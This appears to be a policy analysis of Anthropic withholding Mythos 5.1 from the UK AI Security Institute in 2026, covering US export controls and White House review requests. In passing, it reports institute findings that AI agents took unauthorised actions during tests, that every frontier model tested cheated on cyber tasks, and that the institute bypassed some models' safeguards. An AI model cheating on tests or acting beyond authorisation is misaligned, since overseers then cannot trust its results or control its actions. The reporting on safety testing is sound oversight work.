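The institute, founded in November 2023, is part of the British government. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It measures what the models can do and looks for ways around their safeguards, but it can't demand a model or delay a launch. In April 2026 it published test results for a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

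The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Outsiders can't easily check this. When asked in January 2026 which companies had submitted their latest models, a minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### The June export ban

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use that the company had launched three days earlier. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans.

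The US Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic suggested the flaw was narrow. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to an account in which Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access to end the dispute.

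The ban came too late to prevent British testing of these two models. A minister told the Lords that the institute had tested both before their release.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed.

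Developers had little information about what the government would require next. The June executive order on voluntary testing was to give American officials a preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner", but the threshold for inclusion was classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That month, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process didn't yet exist (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

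Officials and press reports then gave conflicting accounts of who controlled releases. In July an American official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). But CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve the companies' lists of early users (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). In early August it was still unclear how the government would enforce its review process or whether it would publish it (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026)).

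### One confirmed case and several reported ones

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic; the institute's director confirmed that it had no access |
| By September 3 | The institute tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release | The British government and the institute's director |
| September 24 | Politico reports that the White House wants to review new models first | An unnamed US official; a British official the next day |
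| October 12 | Britain says the institute is testing the latest models | A British minister |
| December 1 | The institute publishes tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | The institute; OpenAI says the institute had a pre-release version |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would not get access to test the new models. That claim was based on Politico's report of a request, which doesn't show that both companies complied. OpenAI declined to comment, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

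The request itself is better documented. It came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners.

Some later accounts, such as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, treat the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher dates the American order to September. If that date is right, the order came on the day of the release or later, so it had little or no time to influence the decision. There may have been an earlier private request, but nobody appears to have published its date. Politico said only that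 Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly or to the institute, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The best evidence of American involvement before the release is Anthropic's announcement, in which the company said it was working with the US government to expand access to "domestic and international partners". Anthropic therefore seems to have wanted, or needed, the government's agreement before it gave the model to foreigners. The announcement doesn't show whether officials had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute or the company had done so as a precaution.

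Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations, which excluded the institute and every other foreign body. Anthropic had also limited the Mythos preview to selected partners, but it had not required them to be American, and the institute had tested that model.

The institute's criticism of Anthropic is a less convincing explanation. In August the institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, and Mythos 5 was among the models involved. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra. In July the institute had also found that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing an Anthropic model on September 10, it received Mythos 5 rather than the newer Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic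 was evidently not singling out its British critics.

US testing agreements don't explain why Anthropic changed its practice and left the British institute out in September, because they were already in place when Anthropic gave the institute Mythos 5 in June. The US government had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and both companies had updated theirs by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements could still have made it easier to leave the institute out, as Anthropic may have thought British testing unnecessary when American organisations were testing the model.

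### OpenAI's different choice

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the institute at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Either the American government had finished reviewing Astra before the institute tested it, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed. Either way, American policy at the start of September didn't rule out all British testing before release.

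GPT-6 Astra's abilities don't explain the difference, since OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1's relaxed safeguards don't necessarily explain it either, because the institute tested Astra with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Anthropic had more reason to fear the US government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June, while OpenAI only had to limit a launch. OpenAI was also preparing Astra for general release, so it had more to gain from learning how the model might be misused abroad. The comparison covers only one model from each company, so it can't show which difference mattered.

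### An unclear policy or a clear request

Uncertainty alone could have stopped the British tests. Suppose a British test saves a developer $2 million by finding flaws before release. If the US government objects to the test, it imposes another export ban that costs the developer $100 million. Sharing the model is then worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of an objection is below 2 percent.

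If each new model has a 10 percent chance of drawing a government objection, the developer withholds them all, including the roughly nine in ten that the government would not have objected to. Uncertainty prevents the testing of those models, much as it led forest owners to cut down trees that no woodpecker would have reached.

Anthropic may have been in this position on September 1, having just seen how damaging American disapproval could be. But if officials had already told it to exclude the institute, it was following an instruction rather than guessing. The public record doesn't show which happened.

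The later events fit the second account better. By September 24 the White House had made its wishes fairly plain, at least in private, so a developer that withheld a model after that was probably responding to the request rather than to uncertainty about it. The companies still couldn't be sure how long an American review would take or what would happen if they ignored the request.

The reversal in October made the policy clearer and more permissive. The Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither President Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. But Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini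 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

OpenAI was cooperating with the institute in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company says the institute tested a pre-release version of the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models (RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026)). It is unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

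### What a second tester adds

American testing reduces the harm from losing a British test but probably doesn't remove it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If each institute independently had a 60 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, losing the British test would raise the chance of missing it from 16 to 40 percent. The increase would be smaller if the two institutes used similar methods.

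The House of Lords debate suggests that British tests can find serious problems. One member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister didn't dispute this. The US government restricted the models over a safeguard problem within days of Fable 5's launch, but it isn't clear whether the institute had found that problem.

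Letting the United States go first could also prevent Britain from testing a model before release, even if no one refuses a test. Suppose a model is ready for testing 30 days before launch, an American review takes 20 days and the British tests take 15. If both start at once, they will be done ten days before launch. If the British tests can't begin until the American review ends, the institute will finish them five days after launch, too late to affect the release.

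### Whether a British law would have helped

The case led to calls for Britain to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Mondaq reports that in September a parliamentary committee recommended giving the institute a legal basis, and that OpenAI also wanted the institute to have a central role in any new British system of AI regulation.

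A law requiring testing before a model goes on sale in Britain wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it only to American organisations. Britain could try to require testing of models sold elsewhere, but a developer under contrary orders from Washington would have to disobey one of the two governments or stop selling the model in Britain. A testing law would work better for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose developer wants British customers and has no American order preventing the tests.

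Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, doubts that British access will last. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than two years is "unserious". For now the government depends on AI companies' cooperation. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
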